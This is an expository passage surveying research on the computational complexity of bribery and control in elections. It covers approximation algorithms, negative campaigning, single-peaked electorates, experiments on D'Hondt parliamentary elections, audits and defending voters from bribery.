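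The assumption is a bigger problem for the results that show bribery is easy. Bredereck and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms for the top-choice mode need exact vote counts, which are hard to get before an election. The algorithms are therefore less of a threat than their running times suggest.

Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues, in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections*, suggest that a briber who can only guess the votes should use the budget to improve the favoured candidate's margin over the strongest rival as much as possible, rather than look for the cheapest way to win. The candidate may then win even if the guess is slightly wrong.

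### Briberies that are good enough

A briber may also accept a plan that is close to the best. Brelsford and colleagues argue that an approximation algorithm is much stronger evidence that a problem is easy in practice than a proof that most instances are easy, because the algorithm guarantees a good answer for every instance.

The evidence that bribery is hard is stronger for some voting rules than for others. Plurality bribery with both weights and prices is NP-complete, but an efficient algorithm can approximate the best solution to any desired precision. For Borda with priced voters, Brelsford and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a polynomial approximation factor for the improvement in the margin, unless P = NP. This too is a worst-case result, so bribery could still be easy to approximate in most Borda elections.

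Brandt and colleagues doubt that an approximation with a large factor helps a campaign much. For some control problems, the known algorithms may add up to the minimum number of voters times the logarithm of the number of candidates, and a campaign manager may not have the money to bring in that many extra voters. Smaller factors also matter when the budget is tight. In the running example's approval election with K = 2, the simple method that never uses more than twice the minimum pays three voters when two would be enough.

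*Efficiently Negative* (Zagoury, Keller and colleagues, 2026) applies approximation to *negative campaigning*, in which a campaign attacks opponents rather than promoting its own candidate. In the 2012 US presidential election, one campaign spent 91% of its $492 million budget on negative advertisements and the other 85% of its $404 million. The paper models targeted advertisements that persuade a voter to move one opponent down the ballot. The price does not depend on how far the opponent falls, since the campaign pays to show the advertisement and chooses its content freely.

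Suppose a voter ranks the candidates x, y, P\*, z. For one unit, the campaign can move x to the bottom. Under Borda, x then loses three points and every other candidate gains one. Putting P\* first takes two units, because the campaign must move both x and y below P\*.

Finding the cheapest such campaign is easy under plurality and 1-veto but NP-hard under Borda and under t-approval when t is at least 3. Zagoury and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for Borda that spends at most three times the minimum. For t-approval with m candidates, the factor is the smaller of t and m − t.

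These guarantees hold only if prices do not depend on which candidate the campaign attacks. If the price depends on both the voter and the candidate, then for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm for Borda can guarantee a factor of (1 − ε) ln(m/2 − 1) unless P = NP. This factor grows without limit as the number of candidates increases, so no such algorithm can guarantee a fixed factor either, under the same assumption.

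The destructive problem is much easier. It is in P if the points or the prices are small, and otherwise an algorithm can approximate it to any desired precision.

### Voters who agree on a left–right order

The reductions also need voters whose preferences vary in complicated ways. Political scientists often assume simpler, *single-peaked* preferences, where candidates lie along a line, for example from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With candidates x, y and z in that order, no voter ranks y last. Under approval voting, each voter approves an unbroken block of candidates on the line.

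Brandt and colleagues proved that approval bribery, NP-complete in general, is in P for single-peaked voters. The argument begins with the fact that the briber never needs to pay voters who already approve P\*. Bribing one of them narrows the gap to each rival by at most one vote, while bribing anyone else narrows every gap by at least one. If fewer than K voters disapprove of P\*, the briber can pay them all, and P\* wins. Otherwise P\* gains exactly K approvals, which determines how many approvals each rival must lose.

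The briber then works along the line from left to right. For the leftmost rival who still has too many approvals, the briber should choose, among the voters who approve that rival, the one whose block reaches furthest to the right. Every rival further left has already lost enough approvals, so no other voter who approves this rival can help against more of the remaining ones. When approvals don't form blocks along a line, one voter may help against R2 and another against R3, and neither choice is clearly better.

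The running example cannot come from a single-peaked electorate. The voter for b approves R1 and R4, and the voter for c approves R2 and R4, so R4 would have to stand between R1 and R2. The voter for a approves R1, R2 and R3 but not R4, so those three would not form a block. Without the voter for a, the order R1, R4, R2, R3 works, with P\* at either end.

Real electorates are likely to contain a few voters of this kind. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2011), in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, call them mavericks and give the example of people who vote based on a candidate's religion, race or gender. Approval bribery stays in P if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size. There are then only polynomially many groups of mavericks, so an algorithm can try bribing each group.

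Other problems are more sensitive to mavericks. With three candidates and weighted voters, manipulation under Borda is in P if all voters are single-peaked but NP-complete if there may be one maverick. Plurality bribery with weights and prices is NP-complete even without mavericks, because the reduction from Partition uses only two candidates and every two-candidate election is single-peaked.

*Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* (2015) gives the boundary between easy and hard bribery of single-peaked voters when there are three candidates and the voters are weighted but have no prices. If second place is worth more than last place, the problem is NP-complete when the gap in points between first and last place is more than twice the gap between second and last, and in P otherwise. It is therefore in P for Borda, with 2, 1 and 0 points, where the first gap is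 exactly twice the second, and NP-complete for a rule with 3, 1 and 0 points.

Researchers disagree about how often real voters fit the model. In the 2010 conference version of their paper, Brandt and colleagues describe votes in American presidential elections, the US Supreme Court and university hiring committees as often surprisingly close to single-peaked, but accept that more than one issue drives some electorates. *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) refers to empirical evidence that real elections rarely have the structure that keeps such problems tractable. Both may be right, since an electorate can be close to single-peaked and still have more mavericks than the algorithms allow.

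### Experiments on six national elections

Bredereck and colleagues tested their algorithms on six parliamentary elections, all of which use the D'Hondt method. In the first experiment, they computed the fewest votes that would have to change for a party to win another seat. They compared this optimum with three simple strategies for a briber: taking votes from all rivals in proportion to their size, only from the weakest rival, or only from the strongest. These strategies require much less information than the optimal one.

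The last column of the table shows how many votes the proportional strategy needed as a multiple of the optimum, averaged over all parties:

| Election | Districts | Seats | Threshold | Valid votes (millions) | Proportional strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 2019 | 1 | 183 | 4% | 4.8 | 1.01 |
| Israel 2022 | 1 | 120 | 3.25% | 4.8 | 1.02 |
| Netherlands 2023 | 1 | 150 | 0.67% | 10.4 | 1.18 |
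| Poland 2023 | 41 | 460 | 5% | 21.6 | 1.09 |
| Portugal 2024 | 22 | 230 | None | 6.2 | 1.14 |
| Argentina 2021 | 24 | 127 | 3% | 23.6 | 1.27 |

The low averages for Austria and Israel are slightly misleading. A tiny party needs many votes to reach the threshold, and it hardly matters who loses them. Such parties dominate the averages because each average is the mean cost of a strategy divided by the mean optimal cost.

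The differences are larger for the strongest party. For the Dutch Party for Freedom, the simple strategies needed between 5.0 and 6.6 times as many votes as the optimum. But in Austria, Poland and Portugal, taking votes from the strongest rival was as good as the optimal strategy. To take a seat from Likud, the strongest party in Israel, the simple strategies needed up to 5.6 times as many votes as the optimum.

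The second experiment measured how many seats the strongest party could gain if 0.25% of all votes changed, which is about 12,000 votes in Austria or Israel. In proportion, this should be worth less than one seat. Bredereck and colleagues repeated the calculation for many hypothetical thresholds and found sharp peaks:

| Election | Largest gain for the strongest party | Share of all seats |
|---|---|---|
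| Israel 2022 | 15 seats | 12.5% |
| Austria 2019 | 8 seats | 4.4% |
| Netherlands 2023 | 5 seats | 3.3% |

The peaks mostly occur where another party is just above the threshold, because the briber can push that party below it and free its seats for others. The Austrian data has peaks at 1.87% and 8.10%, the vote shares of JETZT and NEOS. Austria's actual threshold is 4%, so these peaks show what could happen when a party only just qualifies, not what a briber could have done in 2019. In the destructive version, the peaks occur where a party is just below the threshold, because lifting it into parliament takes seats from the strongest party.

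For the third experiment, the researchers merged randomly chosen districts in the three countries that have several. Reducing the number of Polish districts from 41 to 21 multiplied the votes needed to gain a seat by 2.4 and the votes needed to take one away by 4.2. Each figure is an average of only three random mergers, and the increase was not steady, since the multiplier for taking a seat away was 3.8 with 11 districts. Even so, having fewer districts raised the number of votes bribery required in all three countries, which a hardness proof cannot do.

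All three experiments used the top-choice mode, so they do not test the protection that Bredereck and colleagues claim for the second-chance mode. If NEOS fell below the threshold in that mode, its votes would pass to other parties instead of being lost. The strongest party's gain would then depend on how NEOS voters ranked it. Testing this would require data on voters' lower choices, which single-party ballots do not record.

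### Robustness and audits

The number of votes that must change to alter a result also measures how secure the result is, which can help officials decide whether to order an audit. Officials have the ballots once the election is over, so missing information is not a problem for this use. In the top-choice mode, the algorithms of Bredereck and colleagues compute this number exactly.

Hardness is a drawback for this purpose, because under the second-chance mode officials would lose the guarantee that they can compute how close a party came to another seat, just as a briber would. Bredereck and colleagues note that hardness can also be interpreted this way and leave the question to future work. Approval voting avoids the conflict because constructive bribery is hard but the margin of victory is easy to compute.

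The definition of robustness can also matter. A ranking's disagreement with a ballot is the number of pairs of candidates that the two put in opposite orders. The Kemeny rule picks a *consensus ranking*, one whose total disagreement with the ballots is as small as possible. Jain and Thakur (2026), in *Bribery's Influence on Ranked Aggregation*, study a briber who wants to bring a given ranking's total disagreement down to a fixed limit. This problem is in P, even with individual prices, because a bribed voter should submit the given ranking. Making that ranking the consensus is hard, because its total disagreement must then be no higher than that of any other ranking.

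*More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (2014) argues that whether complexity is desirable depends on who has to solve the problem. Some of the researchers' colleagues had told them that publishing efficient algorithms could help people tamper with elections. The researchers replied that open knowledge of each voting system's weaknesses lets people choose one that resists the attacks they fear most.

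### Protecting voters from bribery

A defender could also try to protect voters directly, for example by rewarding them for voting honestly or keeping them away from bribers. *Computational Complexity Characterization of Protecting Elections from Bribery* (Chen, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) gives the defender a budget for this, and the briber then chooses among the unprotected voters. In the approval election for the running example with K = 2, protecting the voter for a is enough, because bribing two of the other voters cannot take an approval from each of the four rivals.

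In general, the defender's problem is harder than the briber's. Checking that a bribery succeeds is easy, but checking a plan for protection requires showing that every possible bribery fails. The defender's problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems about whether some choice succeeds against every possible response. Most researchers believe this class is larger than NP.

Chen and colleagues prove this under 4-approval even when all voters have equal weight and cost one unit to protect or bribe. Their reduction has two groups of voters, and every voter approves three rivals that stand for elements. The defender can protect all but t voters in the first group. Protecting the second group is useless because each of its voters has more identical copies than the defender can afford to protect.

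As in the reduction to approval bribery, the briber must take an approval from each element's rival candidate. The budget is just large enough for this if no two bribed voters approve the same rival. The current leader is another candidate, approved by everyone in the first group, and the briber can overtake the leader only by bribing t voters from that group. The defender therefore wins by leaving t voters unprotected if the briber cannot extend those voters' approvals to an exact cover.

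The problem is easier with a fixed number of candidates and unweighted voters. It is then in P if protecting each voter costs the same as bribing them, and NP-complete if the two prices can differ. If voters have both weights and prices, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for two candidates.
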